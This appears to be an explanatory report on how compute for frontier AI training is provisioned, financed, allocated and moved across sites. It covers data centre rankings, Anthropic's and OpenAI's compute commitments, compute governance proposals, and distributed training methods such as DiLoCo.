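# Provisioning, tracking and withdrawing compute for frontier AI training

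## What frontier training runs on and who controls it

Compute is the processing capacity that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on, or the amount of processing that a task uses. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Often the developer (the company that trains the model) doesn't own these chips. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from cloud companies and, in Anthropic's case, from a rival developer as well.

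Governments have begun to attach legal duties to large amounts of compute. These rules, like most proposals for tracking or halting a dangerous training run, depend on a few physical facts about the hardware and on who controls it.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's chips descend from graphics processors and are still called GPUs. Google designs its own line, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP), and engineers rate a chip by how many it can do per second. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, reaches about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Because fleets mix old chips with much faster new ones, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which the research group Epoch AI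 defines as the peak speed of one H100. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI hardware from satellite images, permits and company filings, and produces most of the public figures on the subject.

Training a frontier model takes far more than a thousand chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 16,000 years to do that much computation, and 100,000 of them would need 58 days. No real job sustains full speed, and at 40% of peak the run would last nearly five months.

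Operators keep chips on that scale in data centres, mounted in tall cabinets called racks that hold them close enough together to exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a frame a little over two metres high and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre uses. Fans can't remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid past the chips and release the heat through large outdoor cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

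*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. Epoch AI defines a data centre by location and ownership. It counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km), share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and contain AI chips. The buildings do not have to be networked together. A data centre can therefore hold several clusters, or only part of a cluster that spans several data centres.

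### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine the text it produces. It gains most of its general knowledge during pretraining, when it works through a vast body of text, predicting each next fragment. After every batch, the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions slightly.

Engineers divide the work among chips in two ways at once. A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, so they split it across several chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times each step. They also run many copies of the split model side by side, each on a different share of the data. Usually, the copies pool their corrections to the weights before any of them starts the next step. A run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, and each time the faster chips wait for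 the slowest chip or cable.

Chips that swap partial results hundreds or thousands of times a second need to be tightly connected. A signal in optical fibre takes about 12.5 milliseconds to cover the 2,500 km from Texas to New York. Epoch AI calculates this figure to show that distance matters little to someone waiting ten seconds for a chatbot's answer, but the same delay would be far too long for these chips. Data centres therefore use the fastest links inside each rack, slower ones between racks, and still slower ones between buildings. Chips pool their corrections only once a step, and this step tolerates more delay, so a run can span distant sites with some loss of speed and reliability. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that single-site training would remain the norm for two more years, because individual sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs. It also called this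 far from clear, because spreading out a run lets a company use spare electricity wherever it is available.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Separate groups of machines can generate them in parallel and send the results to the chips that update the weights, so this stage puts less load on the network than pretraining does.

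Inference means running a finished model, for a customer or for the developer's own staff. Each copy of the model needs only a small group of chips, and the copies do not need to exchange data.

Inference, experiments and final training runs compete for the same machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and R&D, and that in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produced its models. The training runs that a regulator might care about therefore use a minority of a developer's compute.

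### The chain of control

Several parties stand between the raw silicon and a person typing a question, and each has some power over what happens next.

The supply chain starts with the several companies that together make the chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design them, but nearly all rely on one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names two further bottlenecks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-speed memory in the finished package, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Any of these firms can hold up supply, but they don't ordinarily know what a given chip will compute.

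The next party is whoever owns the building and secures its electricity, followed by the operator of the machines, which is called a compute provider when it rents them to others. The operator controls the network through which instructions reach the chips, so it can admit a customer or shut one out. In the crudest case, as Sastry and colleagues note, it can switch the machines off. The developer decides what to train and can stop its own job. The end user, last in line, controls only the requests they send to the finished model.

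At Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas, these roles fall to different companies. Nvidia designed the chips, Crusoe is building the campus, and Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the hardware and OpenAI as its user, so OpenAI is only a developer there. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, SpaceXAI (called xAI before it joined Musk's rocket company SpaceX) owns the chips and trains its own models on them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also lists Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as users, which makes SpaceXAI both a developer and a supplier to a competitor at the same site. Google fills more of these roles than either OpenAI or SpaceXAI, since it designs chips, runs data centres, rents capacity to outsiders and trains its own frontier models.

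How much a company can do to a training run depends on which of these roles it holds and under what contract. Unlike a developer that owns its site, one that rents has a landlord, so at least one outside party can interrupt its run.

### The present scale

As of 6 November 2026, the largest operating AI data centre was a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. It can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The next largest are Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and Abilene, at 824.

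Ranked by computing power instead, the order changes.

| Site | Power for computing hardware (MW) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |

New Carlisle has 10% more power capacity than Colossus 2, but its Amazon Trainium2 chips deliver about a third less peak computing per megawatt than Colossus 2's Nvidia chips. New Carlisle is therefore the largest site by power and Colossus 2 the largest by peak computing, so a rule written in megawatts would cover different sites from one written in FLOP per second. The power ranking is uncertain, because Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and that margin is much wider than New Carlisle's lead. The power and computing figures are capacities, and a site may run below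 them or divide them among many jobs and customers.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, Epoch AI reports. The computing power of the largest single site has grown faster than recent chip sales. Colossus 2 is about eleven times as large as the leading site of two years earlier, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024.

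No single site supplies all of a frontier developer's compute. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts spread over several providers. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips in Indiana and Nvidia's in Memphis, and it also rents Google's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, that perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the running chips. The author, who calls these estimates more tentative than the group's usual work, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a much larger share within a few years.

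### Why policy researchers turned to compute

The fullest early statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware is the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They credit T. Hwang with an earlier version of the idea in 2018. Their argument starts from the three things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and compute. Of these, only compute is physical. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published method at almost no cost, and the copies remain after the original is withdrawn. A chip can be in only one place, and a customer using its full capacity leaves none for anyone else.

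The paper draws four practical advantages from this. Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. Chips can be counted and their speeds are published, so an outsider can work out what a given cluster could train. Access can be denied (the paper calls this "excludable"), because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it. And supply is concentrated in a handful of firms, so a government would need to deal only with those.

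The paper also argues against relying on rules for how people use finished models, which is how the law treats most other products. Copies of a trained model run on modest hardware, and thieves can steal the weights, so an authority could never be confident of finding every copy. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware, and few organizations have the model at that stage.

Data centres are easier to detect than the work done inside them. Sastry and colleagues concede that a satellite image of a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts, and that finding out would require the owner to monitor its customers and report on them, which would clearly reduce their privacy. Epoch AI likewise observes that outsiders often cannot be sure who is using a finished site. Counting compute is also complicated because the speed of a cluster and the total FLOP used to train a model are separate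 quantities, and a rule can apply to either.

The hardest test of denying access to compute has been the United States' restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be around a third of all the compute in China. A data center operator can easily withhold chips from a customer, but chips are evidently harder to track once they are shipped.

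Ownership of AI compute has, if anything, become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Four of the five rent capacity to others, which makes compute providers natural candidates for legal duties. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes requiring providers to secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

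A hardware policy would also miss some risks entirely. Sastry and colleagues point to narrow models that are dangerous but need little compute to train, and to better algorithms that produce the same ability with less compute. They limit their claim to the frontier, where training needs the most compute.

The uses of compute in policy can be grouped under allocation, visibility and enforcement, and each raises a practical question once developers rent and share their machines. For allocation, the question is who gets compute when a few companies own most of it and some of them train rival models. For visibility, it is who can see what a customer does with the compute when the chip owner and the developer are different firms. For enforcement, it is who can take compute away when the developer has other capacity elsewhere.

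## How developers obtain training capacity

A developer that needs chips can rent them by the hour, build its own data centers, or use an arrangement in between. A longer commitment usually brings a lower price and a firmer promise of delivery, but the developer then pays for any machines that sit idle. The best public evidence on these arrangements is the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before its initial public offering. A company must disclose its finances and largest obligations in a prospectus.

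| Form of supply | Who owns the chips | Who pays if they sit idle | Lead time | How the developer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptible or on-demand rental | Compute provider | Provider | Almost none, if chips are free | At any time |
| Reserved block | Compute provider | Developer, for the reserved period | Short, if chips are free | When the block ends |
| Dedicated multi-year cluster | Compute provider | Developer, up to a contractual minimum | Often a year or more | Usually only if the provider breaches or delivers late |
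| Chip lease | A company set up to own them | Developer, with a guarantor behind it | Up to a year or more | Only on default |
| Leased data centre | Varies (a landlord owns only the building) | Developer | Up to two years or more | At the end of a lease of ten years or more |
| Self-built data centre | Developer | Developer | Years | By selling it or renting it out |

### From hourly rental to owned buildings

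Cloud companies sell "spot" capacity at an hourly price that moves with demand, and they can reclaim the machines at short notice. On-demand capacity costs more per hour, but customers keep it until they choose to stop. Both work well for small experiments but poorly for a frontier run, because all its chips have to work in step. The podcaster Dwarkesh adds in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that the leading developers can't rely on the spot market because they also need to protect model weights and customers' data, and need blocks of chips large enough to use efficiently.

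With a reserved block, the customer books a number of chips for a set period and pays for the whole period. Such blocks have become hard to find. In 2025 one start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and found no suitable contract, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Cloud companies that used to rent out clusters without a long commitment now ask for multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% up front. Some start-ups also have to find a guarantor.

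A dedicated cluster is hardware that a provider sets aside for one customer for several years. The contract is usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic, for example, must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay Amazon the shortfall (Mint, *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*).

Much of this capacity doesn't exist when the customer signs for it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent 460 megawatts of Nvidia chips for six years from Nscale, a London company. The chips will be at a site in West Virginia that should open at the end of 2027. The company that sells the capacity may also control little of the infrastructure it depends on. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal* describes a Texas site where Hut 8, a former bitcoin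 miner, is constructing the building and will run it. Nvidia leases the building, and Lambda buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to Anthropic.

Developers can also lease chips without going through a cloud provider. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such lease, for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose. It buys the racks in about 16 stages over a little more than a year and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which makes the TPUs for Google, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

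Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the part that it does not. Broadcom's promise explains only some of that gap, because the cheaper debt is also repaid first. Investors were still willing to risk $4.5 billion with only Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks to rely on. That resale value is uncertain. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Even so, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a larger, $63 billion lease of Broadcom equipment to Anthropic, announced on 26 October 2026. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under that deal, UA.News reports.

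Anthropic rents data centre space separately from the chips it leases. Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites with a combined 1.43 gigawatts for computing hardware. Fluidstack, an infrastructure firm, rents the space from these companies and supplies it to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the first lease lasts ten years.

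Anthropic leases both chips and buildings under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. It signs for the building first and delays the larger spending on chips until the space is nearly ready. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out that some of the power and data centre contracts run for 20 years and pass on uncapped fuel costs, whereas the Broadcom chip leases run for five years. Anthropic could therefore still be paying for a gas plant after several generations of chips.

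A developer that builds its own data centre pays nearly all of the cost before the first job starts. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Google and Meta can fund this from their other businesses. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Owners can rent out capacity they don't need, as SpaceX has done.

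### Anthropic's spending and commitments

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. It booked $2.38 billion, or 27%, as the cost of serving paying customers, but gives no separate figure for training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* allowed up to $640 million for free use of Claude and estimated that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Epoch AI estimated an even split at OpenAI in 2025, but it measured computing power rather than spending, so the two companies' splits may be more similar than they appear.

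Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it has no separate training fleet whose cost an outsider could look up. The 27% is a share of the cost of machines that may do several kinds of work, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides which work they do.

Anthropic usually buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Its contract with Microsoft dates from November 2025, and the minimum spending under it began in November 2026. Customers' demand can change a lot in that time. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its needs before, but an overestimate could do more damage. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on a podcast in early 2026 that misjudging the growth of demand by a year could bankrupt the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

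The first public version of Anthropic's prospectus, dated 26 October, left the total of these commitments blank. On 2 November Anthropic put it at $895.4 billion. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). News outlets had already published several smaller totals, which are easy to mistake for competing estimates of the same total.

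| Total | Who published it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September, from a confidential draft | Deals with six partners |
| Over $600 billion | Wall Street Journal, from a later draft | About $450 billion of cloud contracts and over $160 billion of chip leases |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the first public version | Nine named deals, two of them without a fixed commitment |
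| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Signed purchase commitments and leases |

The difference is partly due to timing. Between the September draft and the public version, the ceiling on Anthropic's contract with SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the Microsoft minimum from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

The totals also cover different contracts. The Reuters report, which CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, gives amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and the chip designer AMD that add up to $518 billion. It omits Nscale and Lambda, which the Wall Street Journal included at $86 billion together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

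Tom's Hardware added two items that Anthropic leaves out of its own total: an estimated $125–150 billion for more TPUs between 2028 and 2031, and a supply deal with AMD that the company expects to exceed $20 billion. Without these two items, the named deals total roughly $640 billion. The other $250 billion or so in Anthropic's figure presumably comes from contracts Tom's Hardware did not list, such as those for buildings and power, and perhaps from interest on the leases.

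About $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on data centers falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. At that rate it would spend about $39 billion in a year, so the signed contracts alone imply that its annual spending will nearly double.

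Most of the committed spending is hard to avoid. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the later total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. That leaves about $680 billion, or 76%, as firm commitments. The SpaceX contract, the Nscale contract and the conditional part of the Lambda contract total $200 billion, so they may account for most of the $213.8 billion.

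Anthropic can end even its firm commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that the cloud companies earn the money only as they deliver working capacity, and that Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. The $900 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic has today.

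### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale but postponed it, so investors cannot yet compare its contracts with Anthropic's in detail. Its 2025 announcements included a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, six gigawatts of compute from AMD and ten from Nvidia, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Spread evenly, the Oracle deal would cost $60 billion a year. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year.

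The AMD and Nvidia announcements totalled 16 gigawatts, more than eight times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used that disclosed figure to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Announced capacity may never be built, however. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Wall Street Journal that suppliers have cancelled many announced projects or built much less than they promised.

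OpenAI and Anthropic both rent large amounts of compute, and Anthropic's spending is catching up with OpenAI's. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

### Dividing compute inside a company

Developers divide their computing capacity among training runs, research and customers, partly through routine scheduling. Anthropic has written software that distributes jobs across its Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic was using about a million of Amazon's chips in October 2025, most of them to run Claude for customers. The company switched some to training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when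 customer use rose again.

Choosing between projects is more contentious. The Wall Street Journal's reporting in October 2026, much of it from unnamed sources, describes Google's researchers as fiercely divided over who gets compute. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher. Less than two years later, Shazeer told a team that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Google has a formal allocation process, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves capacity to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran the company's AI lab DeepMind until August, has expressed frustration that long-term research gets too little compute.

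Google designs its own chips and expects to spend up to $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, so neither a small budget nor an unwilling outside supplier explains these disputes. Google must also supply outside customers. Anthropic alone, whose models compete with Google's, has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google through July 2033.

A developer short of compute could earn money by using its training chips to serve customers instead. Dwarkesh argues that the leading developers resist moving more of their compute to customers because they expect their current models to look poor within a year and want to train better ones. Developers differ in how they decide the split, but a senior executive can evidently enlarge or shrink a training project by reallocating chips the company already has.

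### Rising prices and the limits of flexibility

Rental prices have risen along with demand. The Wall Street Journal, citing the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, reports that an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more per hour in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. This is unusual for a chip released in 2022, because older hardware normally gets cheaper as faster models replace it. Spot prices have risen by more than 40% since a low in February.

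The large, secure clusters that frontier developers want cost even more. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for about 110,000 recent Nvidia GPUs, or roughly $11 per chip-hour. Dwarkesh puts this at about twice the spot price.

Dwarkesh expects compute prices to keep rising. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while the leading developers' compute only triples, so customers are paying more for each hour of computing, and developers can afford to bid more for it. This argument depends on revenue continuing to grow that fast, and there are signs that it won't. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the second. A year at that lower rate would increase revenue less than fivefold.

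Infobae reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, when demand exceeded its contracted capacity, and told investors that such capacity costs far more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The purchase equalled about half of the quarter's compute bill, although some of the compute may have been for later use. A frontier developer with enough money can therefore add a lot of capacity in months rather than years.

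A developer can buy computing capacity only if another company is willing to sell it. Meta considered giving Anthropic chips in 2026 but decided against it for the time being, people familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic has told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor, have not been willing to supply all the capacity it needs.

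Long contracts don't remove this dependence, because suppliers can fail to deliver. Lambda missed a deadline to secure a building, so Anthropic may end $34.9 billion of that contract, and the Nscale deal relies on financing that no one had found by mid-November, according to the analyst Nick Patience.

Capacity is harder to cut than to add. Because three quarters of its commitments are firm, Anthropic would save little money in the short run by training less. But it could use the freed machines to serve customers, who want more than it can supply. In a November 2026 survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month. As long as that shortage lasts, a developer can pause a training run and earn money from the same chips. If demand fell, it would still have to pay for the chips, and more training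 would be one of the cheapest uses for them.

A developer can move chips between training and customers within a day, but the total it will have over the coming year depends mostly on contracts it has already signed and on whether suppliers deliver. To get more, it needs a company with capacity to spare. For Anthropic in 2026, that company was a direct rival.

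## How work moves from a developer's own sites to external capacity

Overflow, which engineers call bursting, means moving work that exceeds a developer's own or primary capacity onto external capacity, such as machines rented from another company. A chatbot can overflow onto new machines within days, but a large pretraining run generally can't, mainly because its chips exchange so much data.

### From a full queue to an outside machine

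Researchers and product teams submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips. When the jobs need more chips than are free, a queue forms, and the scheduler or an engineer selects jobs that could run elsewhere. These jobs must suit the external chips and be able to run without constant contact with the developer's own machines. The developer must also be willing to send the job's data and weights to someone else's data center.

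Jobs can queue while chips sit idle if the idle chips are in the wrong places. On Google's early TPU machines, a 128-chip job needed a block of 128 adjacent idle chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) notes that such blocks get much harder to find as jobs grow. Google's later machines use optical switches to connect separate blocks of 64 chips, so the scheduler can run a large job on blocks that aren't next to one another.

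The developer's tools then copy the program, its input data and usually a model's weights to the outside site. After the job runs there, the developer collects the results, such as test scores, generated text or a new version of the weights. On a rental of several years, most of this copying happens once, and the scheduler can then send jobs to the outside site as well as the developer's own.

Large companies already automate the placement of work across their own sites. *AuroraRL* (2026) cites MAST, a Meta scheduler that places training jobs across regions. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that lets the company shift work among its Fairwater data centres as demand changes. According to Microsoft, training now consists of several kinds of job, including pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning and the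 generation of synthetic data. A scheduler can keep some of these on the developer's own sites and send the rest elsewhere.

### Which jobs move easily

How well a job moves depends on what has to travel between sites while it runs, and how often.

| Workload | What travels between sites | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Weights once per model, then requests and answers | Easily |
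| Evaluations (tests of a model) | Weights once per version, then scores | Easily |
| Data generation (a model writes text for later training) | Weights once per model, then the text | Easily |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | New weights every step or every few steps, and finished attempts | Fairly easily |
| Pretraining split across sites | Corrections to every weight, usually at every step | With difficulty |

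Rollouts, the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, are a form of inference, and developers can run them on the same machines as other inference. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, describes a single inference fleet that serves customers, runs evaluations and generates rollouts. The fleet's control software can start serving a new model in seconds.

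Unlike a machine serving a chatbot, a rollout machine needs new weights repeatedly because the model changes as it learns. *AuroraRL* identifies this as the bottleneck when reinforcement learning spans regions, because one central group of chips has to keep sending new weights to scattered workers. *ROSE* (2026) reports that a transfer between clusters can take up to 145 seconds, even over InfiniBand, a fast network that rarely connects data centres.

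Engineers have found several ways to hide that delay. Rollout machines can keep working with weights that are two to five steps old while the new ones travel, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). *ROSE* sends the weights in the background and generates rollouts in the spare moments of chips that are serving customers. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) shrinks the transfer by sending only changed weights. *RLBoost* (2025) uses cheap machines that the cloud company can reclaim at any time. Each fetches the latest weights when it joins, without making the others wait.

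Companies use such arrangements in production. Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 with GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Training, inference and the practice environments ran as separate services, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports many outages in the supporting services that didn't stop the training job. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar separation that let each part scale independently.

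Rollouts can also make up most of the work. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its 2025 model INTELLECT-2 on more than 800 machines across the internet. Epoch AI reports that the machines producing rollouts used about four times as much compute as the chips that updated the weights, so roughly four fifths of the run's compute went to work that could be done elsewhere. Prime Intellect had deliberately shifted work towards rollouts, so the share may be lower for other developers. Still, a developer that relies more on reinforcement learning can send more of its training to other sites.

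### The bandwidth problem in pretraining

Some of the traffic between chips during pretraining has to stay within a single rack, so it can't run between buildings. Most frontier models are now "mixtures of experts", in which each fragment of text passes through only a few specialised parts of the model, and those parts sit on different chips. According to Nvidia, the chips must therefore exchange data at every layer of the model in every training step, and small delays add up until adding GPUs no longer makes training faster.

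A developer can put a complete copy of the model at each site, so that only the gradients, the corrections calculated once per training step, have to travel between sites. For a model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (weights) and 2 bytes per gradient, the gradients for each step total 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 400 gigabits per second needs 40 seconds to move them.

A training step can be much shorter than that. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 100-day run with about 1.8 million steps, each just under 5 seconds long. If the chips sat idle during every 40-second transfer, they would work for 5 seconds in every 45, and the run would take 900 days.

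One solution is a much faster link. Keeping the transfer to a quarter of a second, or 5% of the step, would take 64 terabits per second, equal to 160 such links. Epoch AI made the same calculation for a far bigger model, with 72 trillion parameters, trained across 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre. Neighbouring sites would need 6 petabits per second between them, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI estimated the network's cost at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Bandwidth is therefore a fairly small expense for a company that lays its own fibre and plans to use it for years. A developer that rents a site for a year or two has less reason to pay for such a link, and less time to get the permits.

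The sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges. At each exchange, the training software averages the changes in the sites' weights since the last one and uses the result to update a shared copy. Each exchange is as large as before, but the chips do much more work between exchanges.

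| Steps between exchanges | Computing time | Transfer time | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 40 s | 89% |
| 10 | 50 s | 40 s | 44% |
| 100 | 500 s | 40 s | 7% |
| 500 | 2,500 s | 40 s | 2% |

Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 would cut the transfer further, to 10 seconds. Later versions of DiLoCo also send the model in fragments while the chips keep computing. With 24 fragments and one exchange per step, each transfer in the example would take 1.7 seconds, which fits inside a 5-second step.

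Some quality is lost because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between them with only a small drop in quality. But the drop grows with the number of copies, and Epoch AI calculates from later experiments that going from one copy to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting training compute by a third.

### Training across several sites

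Google has trained frontier models across data centres since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes a training run for its largest model that combined gradients across sites at every step, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same approach with several groups of 8,960 TPUs each. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

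Companies mostly keep secret how far apart the sites used for a single training run are. Epoch AI describes the Gemini 2.5 buildings as near one another. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that nobody outside the companies knows how far apart the sites for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were. These runs are good evidence that a frontier model can be trained across several buildings on a company's own fast network, but weaker evidence that a run could extend to a rented site several states away.

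Other companies are building for longer distances. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes a network of sites that supports a single training job. Lockwood quotes up to 400 terabits per second for Microsoft's long-distance AI network. A tenth of that capacity would carry the example's 2 terabytes in 0.4 seconds. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio links GPUs across several buildings, and Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta used the first stage to train its Muse Wonder models. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* cautioned in November 2026 that faster links alone won't make distant sites work as one.

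The most detailed recent results on slow links come from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require all the sites to exchange data at the same time. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model. A coordinating program on ordinary processors collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends the merged fragment back. The program needs only one learner to proceed, but it waits briefly for others when there is time to spare. If a learner drops out, the program leaves it out of the merge until it returns.

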